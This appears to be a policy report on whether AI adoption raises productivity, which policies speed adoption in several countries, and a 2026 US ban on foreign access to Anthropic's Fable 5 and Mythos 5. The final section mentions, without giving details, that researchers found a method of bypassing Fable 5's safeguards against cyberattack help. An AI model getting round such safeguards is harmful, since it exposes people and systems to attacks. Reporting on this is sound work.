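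A gain of 4% is worth having, but it is much too small to meet the forecasts. If adoption rose by 42 percentage points, as in the OECD's medium scenario, and each new adopter gained 4%, productivity would be 1.7% higher after ten years, or about 0.17 percentage points a year instead of the forecast 0.97. The figure could grow as firms learn and models improve, and it would be higher if most of the adopters were large. The gain also came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment or software, so part of the extra output went on paying for it.

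*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large American companies at different levels of AI adoption from 2016 to 2025 and finds that the heavier users did not consistently bring in more revenue per employee. The comparison can't establish cause in either direction, and revenue per employee depends on prices and outsourcing as well as on how well people work.

Executives report small gains so far and expect larger ones. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans expected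 2.25%. In a larger survey in the summer of 2026, nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries reported an average gain of 0.2% a year over the past three years and expected 0.6% a year over the next three. The past gain adds up to about 0.6% over three years, close to what Acemoglu had allowed for a whole decade.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, mostly finance chiefs, about the effects of AI for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They calculated a productivity gain of about 0.6% in 2025 from the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to AI. When they asked about productivity directly, the average answer was 1.8%, according to the *AI Survey Appendix*. Baslandze and colleagues think the calculated gain is lower because the revenue has yet to arrive, or because sales don't capture some improvements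 in quality. The executives may also have been too optimistic, as the developers in METR's study were.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on productivity across the American economy was still small in mid-2026. American productivity has grown faster recently, but they think the causes probably predate generative AI. Most firms used it lightly or not at all.

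### Why gains can come years after the purchase

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up about eight years later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such delays with a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips before it rises.

A firm with 100 employees might take five of them off their usual work for a year to clean up its data, train colleagues and redesign how orders pass through the office. It would pay the same wages but produce about 5% less, so its productivity would appear to fall. If everyone returned in the second year and output rose to 4% above its old level, the firm would need another 15 months to make up for the lost production. Anyone who judged the project after the first year would call it a failure, because company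 accounts treat the redesign as a cost rather than an asset.

Saved time also has to turn into something customers will pay for. Among the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some of the new tasks Humlum and Vestergaard recorded consist of checking AI output. Speeding up one step in a process may only lengthen the queue for the next. A lawyer who drafts a claim in half the time still waits for the same court date, and someone still has to review a programmer's extra code.

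The J-curve argument can make disappointing results from AI spending look like progress, but it can be tested. If it is right, firms that paid early for training and reorganisation should pull ahead of those that only bought subscriptions. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* reports larger gains among European firms that also invested in software, data or training, which fits this prediction. Danish workplaces that had made such efforts showed no difference in hiring or total pay by the end of 2024, though only two years had passed since ChatGPT's release.

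Many firms may see no delayed productivity gains from AI because they have invested so little in it. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median large American company planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median smaller one $357, mostly on subscriptions and other running costs. A firm can use a subscription as soon as it buys one. If productivity has barely improved after a year and the firm has changed nothing else, waiting longer won't help much, except that the models will get better.

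### Have high-adoption countries grown faster?

A fast-adopter strategy depends on AI adoption raising a country's productivity, and nobody appears to have shown that it does. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, is the nearest thing to a test. It compares European countries from 2021 to 2025, controlling for permanent differences between them, such as Denmark always being richer than Romania. It found that labour productivity and AI adoption tended to rise together. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, which many firms were using before chatbots became popular, so the result is only indirect evidence about generative AI. The method also can't rule out that something else, such as a recovery in investment, raised both. The association's members want help with adoption,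 which is another reason to wait for an independent study.

Comparing growth rates gives contradictory answers, depending on which countries are compared. Singapore and the UAE, the two leaders in Microsoft's ranking, each grew by about 4% in 2024. New Zealand ranked seventh in early 2026, but its economy shrank in 2024. The American economy grew by 2.8% that year and the French economy by about 1%, although a much larger share of people use AI in France. Ireland's GDP rose by more than 10% in 2025, largely because foreign drug companies there exported more.

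The likely effect is also too small to see in such figures. In the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI was 16.6 percentage points higher in France than in the United States. If all those extra users were working and saved 3% of their time, as in Denmark, and all the saved time became extra output, French output would be 0.5% higher. That is about 0.17% a year if the gain built up over three years, and statistical offices often revise their growth figures by more than that. The lack of a visible link since 2023 is therefore weak evidence against a productivity gain from adoption.

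A link between AI adoption and growth would be hard to interpret even if it appeared, because rich countries with good infrastructure adopt AI early and would probably have done well anyway. The United States has also gained from building AI. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in investment in data centres and their equipment, which counts towards GDP whether or not anyone uses the computers productively. A country that only adopts AI gets none of that investment, so American growth is a poor guide to what Britain or New Zealand could expect.

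*AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 Financial Times survey, 54% of 94 economists expected many or nearly all G20 economies to see significant gains in growth and productivity from AI over the next decade. This supports the idea that countries without frontier developers can benefit, but the survey measured expectations rather than observed gains.

Comparing industries within each country would be more informative. If adoption raises productivity, productivity growth in finance and software should have sped up relative to construction, and by more in countries where firms use AI heavily than in similar countries where they don't. A drug-export boom or an oil price rise would distort this comparison much less. Researchers would need consistent figures on how deeply each industry uses AI, which governments do not yet collect. In June 2026 Reeves announced that large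 British companies had promised to share data with a new AI Economics Institute. That data could support the British part of the comparison, but other countries would have to collect the same information.

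## Which policies speed up adoption, and what shows that they work?

In early 2025, 80% of British businesses with at least five employees neither used AI nor planned to. The figure comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of the people responsible for technology at 3,500 firms. Only 16% used AI, and 51% thought it was not relevant to them. A government will struggle to reach such firms, because an owner who sees no use for AI is unlikely to apply for a grant to buy it.

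### What holds firms back

According to the UK government, the most common obstacle was the lack of an identified use, which 71% of firms cited. Limited skills came next, at 60%. The government treats the 71% as a gap in knowledge, which managers could close by working out where AI fits into their business. But the survey's phrase, "lack of identified need", also covers a roofer who has looked at AI and found nothing worth paying for. In construction, 88% of firms had no plans to use AI, and few of the industry's tasks are exposed to it, so some firms that seem slow to adopt AI may be right not to use it.

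Obstacles that many firms mention aren't always serious. Among firms that mentioned ethical concerns, 80% rated them as significant, compared with 76% for high costs and 72% for unclear regulation. Yet most firms said that doubts about trusting AI had not stopped or delayed them. Cost troubled large firms (90%) more than the smallest ones (72%), probably because a large firm has to connect AI to old computer systems and retrain whole departments, while a small one can just buy a few subscriptions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Technology Adoption Review* also found that cost was one of the most consistently cited barriers, but it covered new technology in general, much of which costs far more than a chatbot.

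Many New Zealand firms also lack expertise in AI. In one survey quoted in MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*, 43% of firms that didn't use AI gave this as their main reason. In another survey, 97% of workers had heard of AI but only 34% could clearly explain what it is.

The share of British firms with at least ten employees that use AI almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (2026). Over the same period, the average number of AI technologies per business rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6. That number is a crude measure of how deeply firms use AI, since a firm could reorganise its work around one technology. Still, the two trends suggest that firms need less help to start using AI than to use it for more of their work.

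Rapid growth in AI use also makes adoption policies hard to judge. The numbers of courses completed and licences issued show only that a programme ran. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose 20% of the firms in a programme used AI when it began and 35% did a year later. If similar firms outside the programme went from 20% to 32%, the programme's effect was 3 percentage points, and the other 12 would have happened without it. Few governments have published this kind of comparison for an AI programme.

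### Training

Britain has one of the largest training targets. Its AI Skills Boost programme offers free online courses to all adults, and the government wants to train 10 million workers, about three in ten, by 2030. People had completed more than 1.7 million courses by June 2026, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. That figure counts a person once for each course completed, so the number of people trained is lower. It also doesn't measure whether any of them now work differently.

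Singapore has a smaller target but ties it more closely to people's jobs. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *National AI Impact Programme* (2026) builds on the National AI Strategy 2.0 of December 2023 and aims to make 100,000 workers "AI bilingual", or able to combine AI with expertise in their own field. It starts with accountants and lawyers, who learn to redesign tasks such as financial reporting and contract review. GovTech, the government's technology agency, gives a good reason for this approach. In its account of an AI training project, learners struggle to apply generic lessons to their own work, and their use of AI fades after the course unless something keeps the habit going.

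Since the 2025–26 school year, the UAE's public schools have taught AI from kindergarten to the final grade. These lessons may matter a great deal in the 2030s, but they can't explain why the UAE led Microsoft's ranking in the first half of 2025, because they hadn't started yet.

The evidence that training deepens AI use is suggestive at best, because Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey can't separate the effect of training from the effect of staff enthusiasm. A public online course is also a much weaker policy than training from an employer who wants the work done differently.

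### Grants and tax relief for firms

One instructive failure is Help to Grow: Digital, a British scheme that subsidised ordinary business software. It opened in January 2022 with a planned budget of £296 million and offered smaller firms half the cost of new software, up to £5,000. The government aimed to support 100,000 firms by March 2025 but closed the scheme to applications after 13 months. Firms had redeemed 830 vouchers, according to RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023).

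The scheme's final cost was £19.8 million, according to a letter from the minister responsible that corrected an earlier figure (Hollinrake, 2024). That is almost £24,000 for each redeemed voucher. Even if every firm had received the full £5,000, the discounts would have totalled £4.2 million, so at least 79% of the money went on other things, such as setting up and running the scheme. The cost per firm would have been much lower if more firms had taken part.

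RSM UK Consulting attributed the low uptake mainly to firms not knowing about the scheme. National advertising didn't reach them, and officials had made little use of chambers of commerce and other local bodies. The scheme also offered a narrow choice of software, at first only accounting software and systems for managing customer records. Online-shop software came six months later. Officials had become wary of fraud after the pandemic support schemes, so they vetted products strictly and changed the rules slowly. Many firms that applied already knew what software they wanted, so the scheme largely missed the less digitally aware firms it was meant for.

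Firms that used the voucher generally liked it. In a follow-up survey, 75% said they would not have bought the software without it, and the most commonly reported benefit was saved time. But only 106 firms answered, 9% of those asked. The evaluators had planned to compare participants with similar firms, but dropped the comparison when the scheme closed.

Singapore's Productivity Solutions Grant works in much the same way. The government approves a list of software and pays part of the price, but the grant has run longer and offered more choice.

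| | Help to Grow: Digital (UK) | Productivity Solutions Grant (Singapore) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cost paid | 50%, up to £5,000 | Up to 70%, then up to 80% from April 2020 |
| Software on offer | Two general types, later three | General tools, plus special ones for 15 sectors by 2020 |
| Firms in the first year | 830 | 715 |
| What happened next | Closed after 13 months | 9,545 new firms in 2020 |
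| Change in value added per worker | Not measured | +3.0% |

The Singaporean figures come from *Impact Evaluation of SMEs Go Digital Programme* (2023), a study published by the trade ministry. It followed firms from 2017 to 2020 and compared changes at grant recipients with changes at other firms in the same sector and year. Value added per worker rose by 3.0%, revenue by 2.2% and employment by 1.0%. A second grant, for basic tools such as payroll software, raised value added per worker by 1.8%. The very smallest firms gained most.

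Software made for one sector raised value added per worker by 4.0%, compared with 2.4% for general software. The gain from specialised software was 10.3% in the security industry, where cameras and analysis software could replace some patrols. A firm with a specialised tool doesn't have to work out what the software is for, which is the problem most British firms reported with AI.

The study was not a randomised trial, so the grants may not have caused all of the improvement it found. Firms that received grants had been less productive than others beforehand. If some of them applied after an unusually bad year, part of their improvement would have happened anyway. An ambitious owner might also have applied for a grant and opened a second shop in the same year. The study left out firms that closed, so it may overstate the benefit. It also doesn't show how many recipients would have bought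 the software at full price.

Britain's voucher and Singapore's grant attracted similar numbers of firms in their first year, although Britain had identified about 500,000 eligible firms, more than Singapore has in total. Use of the grant grew sharply in 2020, when the pandemic forced firms to work online and the government raised the subsidy. Britain may have ended its scheme too early, but Singapore's later growth doesn't prove that more firms would have taken up the voucher.

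Singapore is now applying the same approach to AI. It plans to raise the share of AI products on the approved list from 30% to 50%, and to help 10,000 firms, roughly 3% of all its businesses, adopt AI over three years. A separate programme will give tailored support to a few firms that want to transform themselves completely.

Singapore's 2026 budget also lets businesses deduct 400% of their AI spending from taxable profits, on up to S$50,000 a year for two years (Ministry of Finance, *Annex C-1*, 2026). A firm that pays the standard 17% tax rate and spends the full S$50,000 would save S$34,000 in tax, instead of S$8,500 with an ordinary deduction. That reduces its net cost from S$41,500 to S$16,000. A firm that had already planned to spend the money would gain the extra S$25,500 without changing its plans. A firm with no taxable profit would get no immediate help, because the cash payment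 that the government offers for some other kinds of innovation doesn't cover AI spending.

Subsidies may take longer to pay off for AI than for payroll software. *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and Its Effects on Firm Performance* (2026), a later study from Singapore's trade ministry, identified 1,555 firms that had advertised jobs involving AI between 2018 and 2024. Their revenue and staff numbers grew after they started using AI, but neither productivity nor profit rose by a statistically significant amount within four years. These firms were hiring specialists, so the result may not apply to a café that buys a subsidised ordering system. The study also found that firms usually adopted other digital tools before AI. An AI grant may therefore do little for a firm that still keeps its records on paper.

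Britain's equivalent is BridgeAI, which received £100 million in the June 2026 package. Firms can apply for grants to test advanced AI tools in their daily operations. The whole package totals more than £200 million. It also includes £53 million for other adoption projects and £5 million for each AI Growth Zone, an area the government has chosen for data centres. Spread over Britain's roughly 1.4 million employers, £200 million is about £140 each. If BridgeAI grants averaged £50,000, its £100 million would reach 2,000 firms.

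BridgeAI could repeat one of the voucher scheme's mistakes because it matches British businesses with British AI suppliers. This helps the suppliers, but a firm whose best option is foreign may find nothing suitable. The Next Web (2026) questions more broadly whether this kind of public investment changes how firms use tools they already have.

### Free access to commercial AI tools

Governments can also pay for AI tools. Since 16 September 2026, Singaporeans aged 18 and over who attend one of more than 200 listed courses have been able to claim six months of a premium AI service (Tan, 2026, *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*). The options include ChatGPT Plus and Manus AI (Oh, 2026, *New skills agency opens one-stop career hub*). ChatGPT Plus normally costs $20 a month, so 300,000 six-month subscriptions would cost $36 million before any discount.

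The scheme is more likely to deepen AI use than to broaden it. Singapore's digital development minister told Parliament that about seven in ten workers already used AI in some way, but only 15% of smaller firms did (Teo, 2026, *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*). Many employees therefore use AI at firms that haven't adopted it. A better model may help them do more, but they can't redesign how the company processes orders.

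In May 2026 an MP asked how the government would judge whether the scheme had worked. In its *Written Answer to PQ on Complimentary Subscription to Premium AI Tools* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Manpower promised to track how many people claim a subscription, how they use it and whether they continue after the six months. It may also survey their confidence. The most useful measure would be how many people go on to pay for the service themselves. The ministry did not mention comparing them with people who had no subscription, and those who sign up for an AI course are probably keener than average. Giving randomly chosen applicants their subscription six months later than the rest would allow a fair comparison at almost no extra cost.

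Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 by giving about 20,000 upper-secondary students and 3,000 teachers access to AI tools, and by training the teachers. Its main purpose is to improve learning, so a rise in use would not be enough to show that it works.

Randomised trials show that people use AI when they are given access to it, but that giving everyone the same tool can widen the gap between strong and weak firms. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a trial of more than 7,000 employees at 66 companies, some of whom received Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those who received it used it and saved time on simple tasks they did alone, but their wider working habits barely changed, even in teams where many colleagues also had it. The review also covers a trial in Kenya in which small business owners could ask an AI assistant for advice over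 WhatsApp. Owners who were already doing well benefited, while weaker ones gained less or even lost.

### Government as user and customer

The UAE relies most on its own government's use of AI. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, set aside AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) for a 2025–2027 digital strategy that aims to make its government the first in the world to use AI throughout. That is more than $800 for each of its roughly four million residents, compared with about £3 per person for Britain's June package. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Abu Dhabi's money also pays for cloud computing and automating ordinary paperwork.

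Government use of AI could speed up adoption elsewhere by giving local suppliers their first large contract, or by showing cautious firms that a particular use is lawful. Both effects are hard to measure, and Abu Dhabi does not appear to have published an evaluation of either.

Britain has tested whether AI helps government officials, with conflicting results. In late 2024, about 20,000 civil servants used Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The business department evaluated its own trial of 1,000 licences over the same months. Its staff were satisfied and reported saving time, but the department found no evidence that they had become more productive. The department's finding deserves more weight, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, as METR's study of software developers showed.

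New Zealand has relied on smaller steps, such as AI classes for senior officials. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment also used AI to help research and draft the national AI strategy, partly to show that the government was willing to use the technology it recommends, though probably few business owners noticed.

### Sector plans and peer networks

British ministers asked eight business leaders, called AI champions, to write adoption plans for their industries. Six plans appeared at the June summit. The manufacturing plan proposes "lighthouse factories", sites that use AI throughout their operations and that other manufacturers can learn from. *AI Adoption Plan Digital and Technologies*, Gallagher's plan for the digital sector, proposes a library of examples, which the trade association techUK has agreed to help build. It also notes that British firms seem to use AI less intensively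 than American ones, and calls for firms to integrate it more deeply.

The plans are not formally government policy. In *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026), techUK welcomed their funding but called delivery "the real test". There was no sign of a plan for defence.

The government says that support for particular sectors works better than general support. The evidence it cites mostly shows that firms face different obstacles depending on their sector and size, which makes tailored support sensible but doesn't prove that it works better. Singapore's results for sector-specific software are stronger evidence.

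The government bases its support for peer networks on a research review by Jibril and Roper (2025), *Factors influencing firms’ adoption of advanced technologies*. It interprets the review as showing that programmes with a peer-group element have generally been effective in Britain and abroad. This is plausible, because a manufacturer is more likely to believe another manufacturer than a software salesman or a minister.

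Britain has also run better tests of adoption policy than most countries. Between 2018 and 2022, its Business Basics programme funded 32 projects that encouraged small firms to adopt existing technology and management methods, and 17 of them were randomised trials, according to the UK government's *Business Basics Programme Final Report*. More than 3,500 firms took part, and the budget was £9.2 million, less than half the cost of the failed voucher scheme.

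Global Entrepreneurship Network reports that five of the 17 trials found positive effects. That is more than we would expect from luck, since about one trial in 20 gives a misleading result by chance. The methods tested in the other 12 may still have worked, because many of the trials were probably too small to detect an effect. Suppose 100 firms get advice, another 100 don't, and 20% of the second group adopt a technology anyway. The trial could reliably detect an effect only if at least about 38% of the advised firms adopted it. Advice that raised adoption to 28% would be well worth having, but the trial would probably miss it.

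### Lighter rules and protected trials

New Zealand relies mainly on light regulation to encourage AI adoption. It has no general AI law and applies existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) has published guidance on using AI responsibly, and is training business mentors and regional advisers to help firms prepare for AI. These mentors and advisers support more than 5,000 businesses a year, but with problems of all kinds, not just AI. MBIE also lists NZ$213 million for tuition and training subsidies under AI skills, but that money supports education in general, so counting it as AI spending would be misleading.

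Light regulation can still leave businesses unsure what is allowed. A clinic that wants to use AI to summarise consultations may care more about whether its plan breaks privacy law than about how strict that law is. In Britain, policy and regulatory uncertainty came up in nearly 60% of responses to the government's technology review, partly because businesses expected the rules to change soon. Strict rules don't necessarily prevent rapid adoption. Denmark, which is subject to the EU's stricter AI law, had the highest business use of AI in the EU in 2025, although many of that law's requirements had not yet taken effect.

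A regulatory sandbox lets firms try a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Singapore plans to review its regulations and create sandboxes for AI in its four priority sectors, according to Singapore Budget's *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*. Britain's new AI Growth Lab will start with legal services and is only advisory. It will help firms understand how to use AI within existing rules, but it can't help a firm that those rules prevent from using AI.

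The best-known evidence on sandboxes comes from the one Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that start-ups raised about 15% more capital after entering it, which suggests that investors valued the regulator's attention. But the study measured funding for the companies that made the products, which doesn't show whether more businesses used them.

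### Data access and domestic data centres

AI can't help much with information that a company has scattered across old systems or that researchers aren't allowed to see. The British plan for life sciences proposes pooling laboratory and patient data from several sources, so that approved researchers can run models on National Health Service (NHS) records without removing them from a secure system. The digital plan proposes practical guidance on data quality. As of June 2026, both were only proposals.

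Public trust can decide whether health data projects go ahead. In 2021 the NHS in England set out to collect patients' records from family doctors for research and planning. More than a million people opted out in one month, and the government postponed the scheme. Safeguards may therefore speed up the use of health data overall, even though they delay its start.

Domestic data centres are a weaker way to raise adoption. A firm in Auckland can use a model that runs in Sydney or Oregon, and for most office work it won't notice the delay. Location matters for organisations that must keep their data in the country, and for machines that need an answer within milliseconds. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to early 2022 because they used so much land and electricity, yet it ranks second in the world for AI use. The £750 million supercomputer that Britain announced in June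 2026 may be valuable for research, but techUK expects it to start running in 2030, too late to help with most of the adoption ministers want.

### How far other countries can copy Singapore and the UAE

Both countries already led in AI adoption before their newest policies began. Singapore ranked second in the first half of 2025, months before the 2026 budget. The share of its small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, and the share of larger firms rose from 44% to 62.5%. These increases followed the National AI Strategy 2.0, but chatbots were also spreading through offices worldwide at the time, and there is no comparison group to show how much the strategy added.

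Singapore and the UAE have some advantages that most governments can't copy. Output per person is nearly twice as high in Singapore as in New Zealand, and both Singapore and the UAE can pay for large programmes without the budget fights that Britain would have. Nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, many of whom came for a job, so recruitment as well as education has shaped its workforce. Singapore is a single city, so an official can visit any factory in the country and return within a few hours.

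Coordination is also easier in Singapore. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister and finance minister, chairs a new National AI Council that includes the ministers for trade, health, manpower, digital development and transport. Another country could set up the same committee quickly, but it would struggle to reproduce the political control behind it, because one party has governed Singapore since 1959 and there are no regional governments to persuade. Britain divides responsibility for health and schools among four governments.

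In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 39% of people in advanced economies said they trusted AI, compared with 57% in emerging ones. A government that puts AI into public services against its voters' wishes may provoke resistance that slows adoption in the long run. Distrust seems to deter businesses less, since most British firms went ahead with AI despite their doubts.

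Other countries could copy Singapore's method of evaluation much more easily than its politics. Its trade ministry could measure the effect of software grants because it could link each grant to the firm's yearly accounts. Britain and New Zealand already hold tax and employment records for their firms, and could evaluate AI grants the same way if they planned for it from the start. They could also copy Singapore's emphasis on tools for particular industries, which doesn't depend on a country being rich or small.

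Singapore's Productivity Solutions Grant reached few firms in its first two years and nearly 10,000 in its third. Britain may find it harder to wait that long, because a British scheme that started as slowly would probably have to survive a change of minister.

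## Can a foreign government cut off access to the models a country relies on?

A foreign government can cut off access to the models a country relies on, and training and grants are of little use to a firm that loses the model it has learned to work with. In June 2026 the US government cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's two most powerful models, with no exception for allies. Fable 5, the one on general sale, was unavailable for about 19 days, though customers could still use Anthropic's older models. The damage depends on which models the government withdraws and for how long.

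### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has filters that block help with cyberattacks, and anyone could subscribe to it. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, so Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations that look for software weaknesses to repair them.

At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter barred every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell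 which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government acted on national security grounds. Officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and worried that foreign military or intelligence services could exploit the model's skill at cyberattacks. The method came from researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic argued that the method exposed nothing dangerous, because several weaker, publicly available models could find the same software flaws. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the danger grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Outsiders had little evidence for judging who was right.

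*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that a second letter on 26 June let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer, because Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

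### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government agreed to a wide release after further testing, and the model went on general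 sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI may have had little freedom to refuse. It had just seen what happened to Anthropic. An executive order of 2 June let developers voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip this step, according to S&P Global (2026).

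The two cases differed for foreign customers. Nobody lost a version of GPT-5.6 they were already using, and most American firms also had to wait. But an informal request is harder to fight than an order because it gives customers no legal document to challenge in court.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs an export licence for a particular product. The department can send these letters without consulting the public first, and has often used them to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one covered every foreigner in the world. It formally required only a licence, but was in effect a ban because Anthropic had none.

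Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation aimed at military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, so it is odd to use it to exclude Canadians.

Using a hosted model may not count as an export, because the user receives answers but not the weights. The US Commerce Department took this view of software used over the internet in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House did so because the existing rules had not traditionally covered such access.

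The government could reply that giving foreigners access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because a rival could copy it through distillation. This means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing, because the same regulations let a foreigner in the United States receive finished software even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone attack computer systems. That might justify blocking those answers, but it hardly explains blocking harmless requests, such as a Danish accountant asking for a summary of a contract.

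Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, after negotiating with Anthropic. The legal doubts therefore did not help foreign users while the ban lasted. Companies risk heavy penalties if they defy an export order, so they will usually comply within hours and dispute it afterwards.

Kessler told Congress that an "is-informed" letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal say in a decision to cut them off.

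### Why Anthropic could not block only foreigners

An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, but none of these shows citizenship. A French engineer in Chicago who pays with an American bank card looks the same to the company as an American customer. Even a passport check would have misclassified some customers, because the rules treat permanent residents of the United States as Americans.

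Business customers are even harder to sort. Many firms build a model into their own software through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The provider can see which bank sent a request, but not whether the person behind it was a cashier in Ohio or a contractor in Manila. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool, automated agent and outside service that might pass requests to the restricted models, which few firms could do in 90 minutes.

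Blocking a whole country is much easier. Websites do it by internet address, and American AI companies already refuse to serve some countries. Determined users can disguise their location, but a bank or a ministry wouldn't build its services on that workaround.

An order that cut off only one or two adopting countries could last longer than the June directive, because it would leave American customers alone and so would probably meet much less resistance. The June directive restricted access by nationality, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from American firms too. More than 100 security and technology executives, from companies including Google, Adobe and Zoom, signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

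### What happened in Britain and the rest of Europe

Tom Tugendhat, a British MP and former security minister, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost the model overnight because of the ban, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports. Another MP, Al Carns, said that British hospitals "were piloting it", according to CXM's *What Anthropic's Fable and Mythos Drama Really Means for Customer Experience Leaders* (2026). Some news coverage went further, describing hospitals that had built Fable 5 into their work.

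No hospital appears to have confirmed any of this publicly. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, long enough for a doctor to try it but very little time for a hospital to start depending on it. Only about 50 organisations had Mythos 5, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, so dozens of British hospitals could have had it only if they made up most of the list. Carns' claim of a pilot is believable, but there is no good evidence that patients' care suffered.

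The evidence about firms is a little better. Every business that had started using Fable 5 lost it, and some had to return to an earlier model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) mentions one British founder who concluded that he should rely less on AI and keep a contingency plan. Most of the other claims of disruption there come from the head of Civo, a British cloud company that would gain customers if firms left American suppliers. He mainly described what might have happened. Security companies had more to lose, because some were already using Mythos to find flaws in their software before attackers did.

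Firms that lost money probably had no claim against their supplier. CXM cites lawyers at Bristows, who found that most AI vendors' standard terms make the customer bear the risk of government action.

The European Commission said that such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published two days after the ban. The Commission then opened talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the bodies that lost access. But on 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's offer to the agency had "not yet concretely materialized", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA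 therefore seems to have lost promised access rather than a tool it was using. That still matters, because the agency helps defend European networks and other organisations already had the model.

Britain asked for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a quote in The Telegraph from an unnamed source close to Trump, who said there was "zero chance" of one. Britain got Fable 5 back when everyone else did, so its close relationship with the United States doesn't seem to have helped.

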